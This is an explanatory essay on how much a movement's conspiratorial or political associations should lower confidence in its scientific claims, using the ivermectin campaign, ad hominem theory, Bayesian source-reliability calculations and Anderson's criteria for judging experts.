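# Judging scientific claims made by activist movements with conspiratorial or political ties

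## What is being judged: the claim, its evidence and the people behind it

Some scientific claims reach the public mainly through a movement, a loose group that campaigns for an empirical claim and for what it thinks should follow from it. Its members may say that a drug cures a disease, and that governments should license it and sack the officials who held it back. Many such movements also promote conspiracy theories, which are explanations that rest on a group's secret plot and usually contradict the account recognised authorities give. Some make a suppression claim, which is that evidence exists, or would exist, but somebody is deliberately keeping it from the public. All of this happened in the campaign for ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug that its supporters promoted as a treatment for COVID-19.

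It is hard to say how far a movement's conspiratorial or political ties should lower confidence in its scientific claims. The ties do matter, because a group that is often wrong about related subjects is an unreliable source. But who supports a drug has no bearing on whether it works. Philosophers of knowledge and argument have studied the general problem, and much of their answer depends on what the hearer is relying on.

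### Claim, evidence, people

"Ivermectin lowers the risk of death from COVID-19" is an empirical claim, and only the drug's effect in patients makes it true or false. The evidence for the claim, such as trials, laboratory work and doctors' reports of their own patients, is a separate matter. Evidence can be poor even when the claim is true, and a sound trial can favour a false claim by chance. The people who present the evidence are a third matter. They may be careful or careless, honest or dishonest, and may hold any number of other opinions.

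Arguments shift between the claim, its evidence and the people behind it without anyone noticing. One person says that a trial found fewer deaths among treated patients. Another replies that the group sharing the trial also thinks phone masts spread the virus. The first answers that critics of the drug take money from its competitors. The last two remarks are about people, and neither speaker learns any more about the trial from them.

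A few terms from probability make it easier to judge the claim, its evidence and the people behind it separately. Probability here means a degree of belief, a number from 0% to 100% for how confident someone should be that something is true.

Suppose a woman on her way to work worries that she left the oven on. She has had this worry about twenty times before and was right once. That one in twenty is a base rate, meaning how often something happens in a relevant group of cases. She has nothing else to go on, so she uses 5% as her prior, the probability she gives the claim before she counts the evidence in question. If she had baked bread that morning, her prior would have been higher than the base rate, because a prior is a judgment about the particular case. Her son, still at home, then texts her that the kitchen is hot. She reckons the kitchen would be hot nine times in ten with the oven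 on, and one time in ten with it off, because of the sun. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9.

In 200 such mornings, the oven is on in 10 and off in 190. The kitchen is hot on 9 of the 10 and on 19 of the 190. The oven is on in 9 of the 28 mornings with a hot kitchen, so the new probability is 32%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by the likelihood ratio gives the same result, odds of 9 to 19. The oven is still probably off despite the fairly strong evidence, because she started with a probability of only 5%.

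Now suppose the son texted "hot" without getting up from his game, and would have done so whether the oven was on or off. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her probability that the oven is on goes back to 5%. It doesn't fall below 5%, because a worthless message that the oven is on is not evidence that it is off. Source reliability is the probability that what a source says depends on whether it is true, and here the son's is zero.

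### Origins and characters

Judging a claim by the people behind it can be a case of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by how it came about when its origin has no bearing on whether it is true. The philosopher Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s, when logicians used it for confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. He gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that she could not win otherwise. It would be a fallacy to infer that her position is wrong, and equally a fallacy to infer that it is right if it had cost her donations. Supporters of a dissenting doctor often make the second mistake when they treat the job he lost as evidence for his claims.

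If a belief came from a process that mostly yields truths, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, that is a good reason to think it true. But an unreliable origin does not show that a belief is false. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. The ball's answer does not change how likely a claim is to be true. If one in twenty drugs of some kind works, a drug that gets a yes from the ball still has a one-in-twenty chance of working.

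A source counts against a claim only if it is what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning that it produces falsehoods more often than truths. He thinks such sources are rare, and gives the example of teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. A movement that adopts claims because health authorities reject them would be similar, and if the authorities are usually right, its endorsement would count against a claim. But someone who already knows that the authorities reject the claim learns little more from the movement's endorsement.

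An ad hominem argument (Latin for "to the person") attacks a speaker in order to discredit the speaker's claim. Textbooks distinguish three versions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives an example of each. In the abusive version, someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because the police arrested her for hunting without a licence. In the circumstantial version, someone rejects a factory owner's pollution studies because the results suit him, even though the studies may be sound. In the third, *tu quoque* ("you too"), someone rejects a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour does not exercise.

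Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* shows that "ad hominem" meant arguing from an opponent's own concessions for most of its history, including in John Locke's *Essay* of 1689. That is a respectable way to argue. Logic textbooks began to use the term mainly for personal attacks, and to call these a fallacy, only around the turn of the twentieth century. Hitchcock thinks they were wrong to do so, because people in real disputes hardly ever reason "she is a bad person, so her claim is false".

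One of Hitchcock's cases involves an activist. In 2006 the actress Brigitte Bardot came to Canada to campaign against the seal hunt, and an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper listing her French convictions for inciting hatred. The convictions have no bearing on seals, but press reports mentioned no arguments from Bardot, only an appeal to stop the hunt, which they covered mainly because she was famous. Hitchcock holds that her standing was open to challenge because she was offering it as the reason to listen. The executive had an obvious interest of his own, and a reader could discount him for it in the same way. If Bardot had published measurements of how long the animals take to die, the letter would not have rebutted them.

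### When the speaker's record counts

Many theorists of argument now agree that a hearer who has only a speaker's word to go on has good reason to ask how trustworthy the speaker is. They disagree about how far that reason extends.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, treats the personal attack as an ordinary form of argument. Whether it holds depends on the answers to certain critical questions: whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether character matters in this sort of discussion, and whether the conclusion is that the hearer should reject the claim outright or only give less weight to the speaker's support for it. His example is a child who answers a parent's warning about cigarettes with "you smoke yourself". The child has a fair point if he is doubting the parent's sincerity, but he commits a fallacy if he rejects the argument, because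 the parent might be able to show him what diseased lungs look like. Brinton, in *Analysis of Argument Strategies of Attack and Cooption*, similarly observes that these arguments typically conclude something about the person in relation to the claim, for instance that nobody should give weight to his opinion on this occasion, and not that the claim is false.

Battaly (2010) argues in *Attacking Character* that a legitimate attack on a speaker's character shows only that one should not believe a thing "solely on her say-so". If a colour-blind witness reports that the car leaving the scene was red, his testimony (his word, as distinct from data that others can inspect) is not enough to establish the colour, though the car may still have been red. A speaker's character also has no bearing on an argument's validity, which depends on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Battaly cites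 the philosopher Lawrence Hinman's remark that an argument of a valid form would be valid even if Hitler advanced it.

Battaly and Walton disagree about when attacks on character are legitimate. By her account, Walton allows them when people are deliberating about what to do, but not when they are inquiring into what is true, so such an attack would be absurd in a physics journal. Battaly replies that physicists who skew their results to win grants have made their claims less likely to be true. Her position seems stronger on medical questions, because the same doubtful testimony bears both on whether a drug works, which is inquiry, and on whether to take it, which is deliberation. She also separates moral from intellectual character. A cruel doctor may be excellent at diagnosis, but a dogmatic one who ignores test results cannot be trusted to diagnose. Similarly, a movement's ugly politics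 is a weaker reason to doubt its claims than a habit of ignoring contrary evidence.

Battaly rests her case on a theory of knowledge as the product of intellectual virtues. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, reaches nearly the same result with a simpler argument. People are mostly truthful, so someone's assertion is some evidence for what they assert. Learning that the speaker is unreliable on the subject cancels that evidence. Bondy calls this an undercutting attack, whereas a rebutting attack aims to show that the claim is false. He notes that "unreliable" does not mean "reliably false". In the oven example's terms, undercutting moves the likelihood ratio of the testimony down towards 1. Rebutting would need a ratio below 1, which a speaker's bad record seldom justifies.

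Adler (2006), in *Confidence in Argument*, describes the common objection that an arguer's biases are irrelevant to whether the argument is good, so raising them is a diversion. This is right when hearers can examine every part of the argument. Battaly counts Adler among those who think a speaker's reliability does matter when hearers cannot independently check what the speaker says. The two positions are compatible because they apply to different situations.

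*Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2016) describes a dispute between two sisters. Marla accuses Carla of stealing her shoes, and Carla says she was asleep. Marla often makes things up and Carla, as far as their mother knows, never has, so the mother believes Carla. Marla complains that her mother is biased. She is right, but the bias is justified because the mother has only the girls' word to go on. The bias would stop mattering if the mother found the shoes under Carla's bed.

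### "Studies prove it"

Suppose an activist tells a neighbour that studies prove ivermectin works, and he has only her word for it. How much her word is worth depends on whether she would say the same thing if the studies were bad or did not exist, so here her record is the right thing to look at. If she has said "studies prove it" about a dozen other remedies that failed, her saying it again should barely raise his confidence that ivermectin works.

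Then she hands him a trial and a file with one row per patient. He can count the deaths in each group and work out the risk ratio, which is the rate of an outcome in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, with 1 meaning no difference. He can also check whether the two groups were alike at the start and whether any patients appear twice. The sums come out the same whether the file came from her or from a professor of medicine, so her opinions about phone masts don't affect them. Philosophers call this screening off, meaning that a fact about the source stops mattering once the hearer has directly checked the evidence it bore on.

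The neighbour still has to trust that whoever entered the data was describing real patients, and that she has not picked the one favourable trial out of ten. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains why the second kind of trust is still needed even when a speaker gives reasons. Young people carrying book bags across a campus are probably students, but learning that they are wearing visitor badges undercuts that inference. Most scientific inferences can likewise be defeated by a further fact, so it is fair to ask whether the speaker has left one out. Bondy deals with the same worry by saying that such arguments carry an unstated premise, that other things are equal, which the hearer accepts on the speaker's word. On either account, the neighbour's remaining doubts are now specific, and he can pursue them by checking where the data came from and searching for other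 trials.

All this assumes that the neighbour can read a trial report. If he can't, and takes her word that the numbers support the drug, he is relying on testimony again. Bondy cites the philosopher Gary Jason for the point that someone who accepts on the arguer's word that the premises support the conclusion is no longer evaluating an argument, only deciding whether to believe a witness. So although a statistician could inspect the file as evidence, nearly everybody else has to rely on someone's word for what it shows.

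### Why nobody escapes judging sources

Most people have to take most of science on trust, because they lack either the training or the time to check it. A cardiologist reading about an antiviral trusts the laboratory's measurements, and the laboratory's staff trust that their reagents are pure. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* quotes the philosopher H. H. Price, who reckoned that in nine cases out of ten people give at least some credence to what they hear or read. Better arguments do not remove the need for trust. As Dutilh Novaes (2020) points out, in a paper that takes vaccine hesitancy as one of its cases, an argument teaches a hearer something new only if she already believes its premises. A patient who distrusts the people who ran a vaccine trial will not be persuaded by a valid argument from its results.

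Someone who sets aside the activists' claim and accepts a health agency's statement has judged two sources and preferred one. That may well be the right choice, but it needs the same care as a decision to believe the activists.

Aikin warns that people who have taken a side tend to find attacks on character relevant when the target is an opponent and irrelevant when it is an ally. He recommends avoiding such attacks wherever there is another way to assess the evidence. This is sound advice for public debate, but a person deciding privately what to believe often has no other way. She can reduce this bias by making her judgment of character explicit enough to check.

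This takes several steps, and the order matters. The first is to calculate how much to discount a claim because of its source, using a formal model of source reliability. The calculation requires an estimate of the source's reliability, so the second step is to choose which of a movement's associations count towards that estimate, using the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's criteria for lay judgments of experts as a guide. The third is to consider the motives of both the activists and their opponents. A claim of suppression then needs its own test, because it would explain away the absence of evidence that would otherwise count against the movement. The next step is to look for true claims that people wrongly dismissed because of who supported them. Deciding how much of the evidence to read comes last, because it depends on how much doubt remains and how much harm a mistake would do.

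## Calculating how far an unreliable source should lower confidence

Suppose the neighbour can't read a trial report and has only the activist's word that the drug works. The activist probably wouldn't say this about a useless drug if she has followed the evidence, but she would say it whether or not the drug worked if she praises every cheap remedy she hears of. He doesn't know which is true, but he may have a rough idea how likely each is, which is enough to do the calculation.

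*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, works out this calculation for scientific instruments. In their model, a scientist doesn't know whether her instrument is fully reliable, reporting a result exactly when the result is there, or no better than a randomizer, with reports unrelated to the facts. Their 2003 book, *Bayesian Epistemology*, applies the same model to witnesses. *Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), applies it to everyday arguments, where people judge both what someone says and who is saying it.

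In this model a report depends on two things, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source. The hearer needs to know how probable the report is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. He gets each figure by averaging over the reliable and the unreliable source. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, and the upright bar means "if", then:

P(report | true) = r × P(report | true, reliable) + (1 − r) × P(report | true, unreliable)

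P(report | false) = r × P(report | false, reliable) + (1 − r) × P(report | false, unreliable)

The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, and the new odds are calculated as in the oven example. Hahn and her co-authors assume that the source's reliability doesn't depend on whether this particular claim is true. That seems safe here, since whether a pill works doesn't affect how careful its supporters are.

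### A worked example

Suppose one in ten drugs of this kind works, so the prior is 10%. A reliable source endorses a drug 80% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, because even careful people sometimes come across misleading trials. An unreliable source endorses it 90% of the time whether or not it works. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Probability that the source is reliable | Report in favour if the drug works | Report in favour if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it works |
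|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 30% | 87% | 66% | 1.32 | 13% |
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

In the 90% row, the source backs a drug that works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one that doesn't with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Out of 1,000 drugs, 100 work, and the source backs 81 of them. It also backs 162 of the 900 that don't work. So 81 of the 243 drugs it backs work, which is 33%.

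The first bit of distrust makes the most difference. A 10% chance that the activist praises everything cuts the likelihood ratio from 8 to 4.5. A careful source rarely backs a useless drug and an indiscriminate one nearly always does, so that small chance accounts for half of the false endorsements. When trust is already low, lowering it further has little effect. Going from 30% to 10% trust moves the probability that the drug works only from 13% to 11%, so it matters little which of those trust levels a movement deserves.

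A claim from a source that deserves no trust has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 10%, as with the son who texted without getting up. If the neighbour had believed the activist and raised his estimate to 33%, learning that she praises everything should bring it back to 10%, but no lower. If all he knows is that cranks support the drug, his estimate should be the same as if they had never mentioned it.

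The answer also depends on how often an unreliable source would endorse a claim, which Bovens and Hartmann call the randomization parameter. In the table it is 90%. Suppose the neighbour also gives a second group a 30% chance of being reliable, but this group, if unreliable, would endorse only one drug in ten. Its endorsement has a ratio of 3.1 and raises his confidence from 10% to 26%, twice the figure in the table. An endorsement from a group that rarely recommends anything is therefore worth considering even when one doubts the group.

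Hahn and colleagues also show that as evidence gets stronger, belief approaches certainty if the source is fully reliable but levels off if the source is only partly reliable. In the example, a source with 30% trust could not raise the neighbour's confidence in the drug above 14%, even if reliable sources never made mistakes about drugs. If the activist claimed that the drug cuts deaths by 90%, instead of only that it helps, he would be no more confident, because he would still have only her word for it.

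Hahn's group also ran two experiments to test whether people combine source and content in this way. In one, 97 sixth-form students in Wales read short dialogues. In some, a man said that a drug was safe because he had read, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email, about one experiment or fifty that found no side effects. Both the number of experiments and the source affected how persuaded the students were. Fifty experiments in *Science* persuaded them by more than the two effects added together, as the multiplication in the model implies.

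In the other, less reassuring experiment, 120 undergraduates read a recommendation for an energy drink, which came from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. When the recommendation consisted of praise from athletes, it changed their beliefs more if it came from the watchdog. When it was full of percentages and "independent scientific tests", the source made no significant difference. There were only 20 students in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But readers who distrust a source should also distrust its statistics, including those that often fill activists' leaflets.

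### How confidence can fall below the prior

Sometimes the right figure really is below 10%, but it takes something more than an untrustworthy source to get there.

A source may be wrong more often than chance. Hahn and her co-authors give the example of a known liar, whose claims make the opposite more likely. If a group backs 40% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, its support has a ratio of two thirds and lowers the probability that a drug works from 10% to 7%. A long list of failures is not enough to show that a group is worse than chance. If one drug in ten works, someone who picks drugs at random will be wrong nine times out of ten. Even the source with 90% reliability in the table is wrong about two of every three drugs it backs, yet its support more than triples the probability. One would also need to know how often the group fails to back drugs that work, which hardly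 anybody records.

People seem able to reason consistently about such sources. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it. On a probabilistic reading, the argument's strength depends on how likely Hitler was to favour bad things compared with good ones. If he had backed 60 of every 100 bad policies and 30 of every 100 good ones, his support would double the odds that a policy is bad. The researchers calculated how convincing the argument should be, using participants' own probabilities in two experiments and supplied frequencies in a third. Participants' judgments matched these calculations well, although the researchers had not adjusted anything to improve the fit.

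Two of those experiments used probabilities that participants supplied, so the match does not show that their assumptions about the source were right. In *Trump supported it?!*, Madsen (2016) asked 252 Americans how likely an unnamed policy was to be good, starting from 50%, given that a named presidential candidate supported it. Bernie Sanders's support raised the average to 65%, and Donald Trump's lowered it to 31%. About 58% of the sample were Democrats, and people rated their own party's candidates higher. Participants also estimated that a politician who was neither trustworthy nor expert would support a good policy 18% of the time and a bad one 71% of the time. They therefore treated such a politician's support as fairly strong evidence that a policy was bad, when it might have been no evidence either way.

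Counting an opponent's support against a policy may be reasonable in politics, since it is some sign that the policy serves aims one doesn't share. But whether a drug lowers the risk of death doesn't depend on anyone's aims, so somebody who carries this habit into medicine will end up with too little confidence in claims the other side supports. The habit may be hard to drop. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) doubt that jurors could ignore a witness's bad character even if a judge told them to. Their study, *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, found that people are very sensitive to whether a personal attack is relevant as evidence.

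Confidence can also fall because claims of the same kind rarely prove true. Suppose the neighbour learns that the drug is an old medicine that did well against a new virus in a test tube, and that only 2% of such drugs go on to help patients. Then he should have started from a prior of 2% instead of 10%. The activist's word, at 30% trust, raises that to 2.6%. The prior depends on the kind of drug, so it would still have been 2% if a famous professor had proposed it.

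He might instead take the class to be all the claims that movements like this one have promoted. If 3% of those proved true, his answer is 3%. He shouldn't also apply a likelihood ratio for the movement's endorsement, because the 3% is already a rate among endorsed claims and he would be counting the endorsement twice. He should also check why the rate is so low. If it is low because these movements mostly take up remedies that have already failed in trials, 3% would be too low for a remedy that nobody has tested yet.

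In practice, the most useful evidence is probably a lack of independent support. A drug that saved many lives would attract support from people with no connection to the movement, such as trial groups, medical societies and health agencies. Suppose there is an 80% chance that independent experts would endorse the drug if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If 100 out of 1,000 drugs work, experts would endorse neither 20 of those nor 810 of the 900 that don't work. The lack of endorsement, not the activist's views on phone masts, therefore lowers the probability that the drug works from 10% to about 2.4% (20 out of 830). Adding her own endorsement at 30% trust raises it only to about 3%.

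Silence counts against a claim only if somebody would have spoken up had the claim been true. Hahn's group discuss a reference letter which says that James is punctual and polite. The letter lowers one's opinion of him as a university candidate, because a teacher who thought him clever would have said so. The same remark from someone who had no way of knowing whether he was clever need not lower it. If there is only an even chance that any independent group has looked at a drug, the likelihood ratio for silence is about 0.63, and confidence of 10% that the drug works falls only to about 7%. In the first month of an epidemic, silence means very little. A suppression claim, if true, would make silence likely even for a drug that works, so such claims need to be tested separately.

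### When the hearer checks for himself

The 80% and 10% in the example can be read as the chances that a good trial finds fewer deaths among treated patients if the drug works and if it doesn't, respectively. A reliable activist truthfully reports what the trial found. Bovens and Hartmann's model has this structure. The truth of the claim affects what the trial finds, and the trial's findings and the source's reliability together affect the report. The source's reliability bears on the claim only through what she says about the trial.

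Once the neighbour has seen for himself what the trial found, the result screens off the activist's reliability, which no longer affects the probability that the drug works. However much he trusted her, that probability is 47% if the trial found fewer deaths and 2.4% if it didn't. Checking the result can help the movement's claim as well as hurt it, since a hearer who didn't trust the activist at all and never looked would have stayed at 10%.

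But reading a trial helps only someone who can tell a good trial from a bad one. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) is an essay by someone who could not do this with rival theories of ancient history. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he does best not to change his mind, though this means ignoring good arguments too. Most people reading a medical paper are somewhere in between. If a reader approves 90% of sound trials and 60% of flawed ones, his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the trial being sound. That is only weak evidence, so the source's reliability still matters a good deal.

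### Ten advocates and one dataset

Suppose the neighbour hears about the drug from ten activists and gives each of them 30% trust. If he treats them as ten separate sources, he will multiply his odds by 1.32 ten times and go from 10% to 64%. That would be right if each activist had formed an opinion from different evidence. If all ten are repeating what one of them said about one study, and would have repeated it whatever it was, the other nine have a likelihood ratio of 1 and his confidence should rise only to 13%.

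Bovens and Hartmann call two reports of a result independent if, once you know whether the result is there, hearing one report doesn't change how likely you are to hear the other. Reports from ten people who each looked up the study meet this condition, unlike reports from ten people who forwarded the same message. But careful readers, however many there are, can establish only what the study found, and the study may be misleading. They can't raise the neighbour's confidence above 47%, the level he would reach by reading the study himself. To go higher, he needs a second study with different patients.

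When the same activist tells him about the study again, his confidence rises from 12.8% to 13.1%. If a second person who has read it separately says the same, it rises to 16% instead. But Bovens and Hartmann found that two positive results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one each from two instruments, if we doubt that the instrument works and it would seldom give a positive result when broken. The second positive is then good evidence that it isn't broken. This doesn't apply to a movement that endorses nearly every claim.

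Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can lower confidence. Suppose the activist says that the drug prevents infection, and later that it also shortens the illness. Each benefit would show up 40% of the time if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't, and the other figures are as before. The first report raises the neighbour's confidence that the drug works from 10% to 11.2%. The second lowers it to 10.7%, which is still above the prior, because it makes him more suspicious that she would say yes to anything.

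### When an implausible claim lowers trust in its source

Even a single report can change how much the neighbour trusts the activist, as the second report did in that case. Suppose he is 90% confident that she is reliable, and she tells him that the drug works. Most drugs like this are useless, so a reliable source would back one only 17% of the time, while an unreliable source would do so 90% of the time. His confidence that she is reliable should fall from 90% to 63%.

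People do tend to trust a source less after it makes an unexpected claim, though the evidence is mixed. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) had 131 people rate someone's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after hearing a claim from that person, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by an average of 1.12, and expected ones raised them by 0.45. When the researchers repeated this with 79 people from an online work site, expected claims had much the same effect, but unexpected claims lowered ratings by only 0.2, which could have been chance. A third experiment, with 416 people, made no mention of reliability. Participants rated a neutral claim 0.64 points higher if the speaker had previously said something expected rather than unexpected,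 so the loss of trust seems to carry over to the next subject.

Collins and colleagues also found that hearing a claim from an unreliable source lowered people's belief in it, by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in another. They infer that people treat some sources as worse than random. A simpler explanation may be that participants first rated the claim with no speaker attached, and may have given it the credit people normally give to a statement. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove that credit and return them to their prior. In any case, how people react to bad sources is a separate question from how they should react. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust, in which the worst sources are no worse than random. Assuming that a movement is at worst random is also the better starting point, if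 Klement is right that sources that mostly get things wrong are rare.

Revising trust in a source is legitimate, but it makes it easy to count one fact twice. The neighbour hears the activist's claim, finds it implausible and lowers his trust in her to 63%. He then uses that figure to work out how strongly her claim counts as evidence, and gets a ratio of 2.1 and a probability of 19%. The right answer is still 33%, because the 10% prior already reflects the claim's implausibility and the formula already allows for the chance that she praises everything. Lowering his trust first counts the implausibility a second time. The 19% would be correct for the next drug she recommends, if that drug also has a prior of 10% and is unrelated to this one, because by then her remark about the first drug is part of her record.

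Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. They think it explains why people who disagree about climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts to trust. A believer can make the same mistake in the other direction. She trusts the movement more because she finds its claim plausible, then believes the claim more firmly because a trusted movement made it. Each side ends up distrusting the other's sources and treats that distrust as independent support for its own view of the drug.

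The neighbour can also count the same fact twice, in the prior and in the adjustment for silence. If he chose 10% partly because no health agency recommends the drug, he has already counted the silence and shouldn't multiply by 0.22 as well. If he gave the activist 30% because she campaigns for this drug, his rating of her already includes his doubts about the drug. It helps to write next to each number the facts it is based on. The reliability figure should be based on what the movement has said and done about other things.

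## Deciding which associations say something about reliability

The neighbour has to estimate the activist's reliability from what he can find out about her. Suppose he learns that she has no medical training, votes for a party he dislikes, shares posts about phone masts, and still quotes a death rate that a doctor publicly corrected. Some of these facts should change his estimate a good deal and others hardly at all, and how much a fact annoys him is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves.

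### Judging the scientist instead of the science

Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) is one of the most influential guides to this problem. Anderson wrote it for citizens who have finished high school and can search the web but can't assess a technical paper. She argues that they can still assess the people making the claims, by asking whether those people have the training and evidence to know, honestly report what they believe, and respond when knowledgeable people object. Anderson calls this last quality epistemic responsibility.

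She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople at the bottom to the leaders of the field at the top. The levels in between include, in ascending order, people with a degree in some distant science, scientists with doctorates in other fields, scientists trained in the field itself, and those who regularly publish research in it. The weight a layperson should give to someone's word rises most steeply from the publishing researchers upwards. An eminent heart surgeon who talks about virology is still near the bottom.

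Anderson counts conflicts of interest, faked data, plagiarism, cherry-picked figures and persistent misrepresentation of what opponents say against a person's honesty. Her signs of irresponsibility include evading peer review, for instance by refusing to share data or by taking results to the press before other experts have seen them, and repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. She also counts it against people if they promote crackpot theories in other fields, such as the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, or if they choose to associate with crackpots by publishing them or publishing in their outlets.

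A layperson can often spot an unanswered refutation without understanding the science. In Anderson's example, a man says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist names six ancient relatives of the modern whale, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move towards the top of the head. The man repeats his claim. If he had objected that two of the six were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but Anderson would not fault him, because he would have been responding to the argument.

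Anderson does not weight her signs, but the model of source reliability suggests how to rank them. Someone who says the same thing before and after a refutation would probably say it whether or not it was true, which makes them an unreliable source. The worst thing the neighbour has found out about the activist is therefore that she kept repeating her death rate after it was corrected. Refusing to share data is nearly as bad, because it stops anyone from checking the claim. Crackpot theories in other fields are weaker evidence because they show only a general habit of mind, and keeping company with crackpots is weaker still because it shows that habit only indirectly.

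Anderson limits these last two signs to theories that the public generally knows to be baseless. Scientists may regard homeopathy as a crackpot theory, but she doesn't count it because many laypeople don't know that. She also wants laypeople to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts, suspend judgment until there is one, and then accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

Anderson tests her criteria on climate change, where they work well, using evidence she found through Wikipedia. Surveys found that 97% of climatologists who actively publish on climate change thought human activity was a significant cause of warming. On the other side, the Oregon Petition claimed 31,072 signers. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who said they had doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

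### Three objections

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected that it takes expertise to recognise a crackpot theory, so laypeople can't use such theories as a sign of unreliability. He also thought that a hierarchy of expertise gives power to whichever group has captured its top positions. In *Scratching where it doesn't itch*, Cormick and Edelsztein (2026) defend Anderson on both points. People can know roughly how AIDS spreads without training in virology, and that is enough to be wary of someone who denies it. If a group captured a science in one country, scientists elsewhere could still expose it, unless the capture was worldwide.

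The defence works for HIV because the cause of AIDS has been common knowledge for decades. It works less well for a new disease, because in the first months of an epidemic the public doesn't yet know which theories are baseless. By Anderson's own rule, this sign can then hardly count against anyone.

Levy (2021), in *Bad Beliefs*, objects that the signs of expertise are imitated so often that laypeople can no longer rely on those signs. A small number of right-wing paediatricians founded the American College of Pediatricians, and many readers mistook its statement on gender reassignment surgery for the view of the whole profession, which the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics represents. Climate sceptics set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format of the official panel's. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional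 material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Levy adds that because the public knows such things happen, it also trusts the real institutions less.

Cormick and Edelsztein reply that a credential may not be enough to make someone an expert, but that lacking one still counts against them. That seems right, and the model also implies that having a credential is still evidence of expertise, though imitation weakens it. If nine in ten real experts and three in ten impostors can show a respectable affiliation, the affiliation has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of expertise.

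Levy advises laypeople to defer to the expert consensus without trying to grade the experts. This saves effort, but they still have to decide which body represents the consensus, and the fake panel is meant to confuse them about that. Levy suspects that he finds one climate website more convincing than its sceptical rivals partly because it is on his side.

Cormick and Edelsztein object that citing the scientific consensus to opponents of vaccines assumes what those opponents dispute, because they usually admit that the consensus exists but say that corruption or a plot produced it. Showing that the experts agree is a good answer to climate sceptics because they, like the tobacco companies before them, deny that agreement.

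Their evidence includes more than 600 Twitter posts from 2020 to 2022 by the Argentine, Peruvian and Chilean branches of Doctors for the Truth, a group that began in Germany and campaigned against COVID-19 vaccines. The experts cited in the posts were accredited specialists 76% of the time in Argentina, 82% in Peru and 64% in Chile, so most were not impostors like those on the Oregon Petition. Some of the group's leading doctors also had no obvious conflict of interest.

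In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Investigators later showed that he had undisclosed interests and had committed fraud, and the journal retracted the paper. He fails all of Anderson's tests. But the philosopher Maya Goldenberg, whom Cormick and Edelsztein quote, thinks that his followers trust him because of his distance from organised science, which reverses the order of Anderson's ladder.

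This is a strong objection if the aim is to persuade people who already believe in the plot. It is weaker for the neighbour, who hasn't decided anything. By Cormick and Edelsztein's own account, the specialists of Doctors for the Truth rank as scientists trained in the field, just below the level where Anderson's weights start to increase. They also did worst on responsibility, because they took claims to the public without submitting them to peer review. So the neighbour can still learn something about the speakers from the criteria, though not whether the consensus is honest.

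### A test for any association

Anderson's list can't cover everything a person might hold against a movement, so a general test is useful. For any association, the neighbour can ask how much more likely the association would be if the claim were false than if it were true. If the association would be equally likely either way, he should ignore it, however distasteful it is.

One of Levy's examples seems to fail this test. Michael Behe is a biochemist who defends "intelligent design", which most scientists regard as creationism presented as science. His own university department posted a notice disowning his views. Levy points out that one would expect such a notice if Behe's claims lacked support, but also if scientists closed ranks against a dissenter. But the two need not be equally likely to produce it. If departments disowned 30% of members who promote baseless theories and 10% of those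 who promote sound but unpopular ones, the notice would be three times as likely for a baseless theory as for a sound but unpopular one. People who disagree about such cases are disagreeing about how often scientists punish people who are right.

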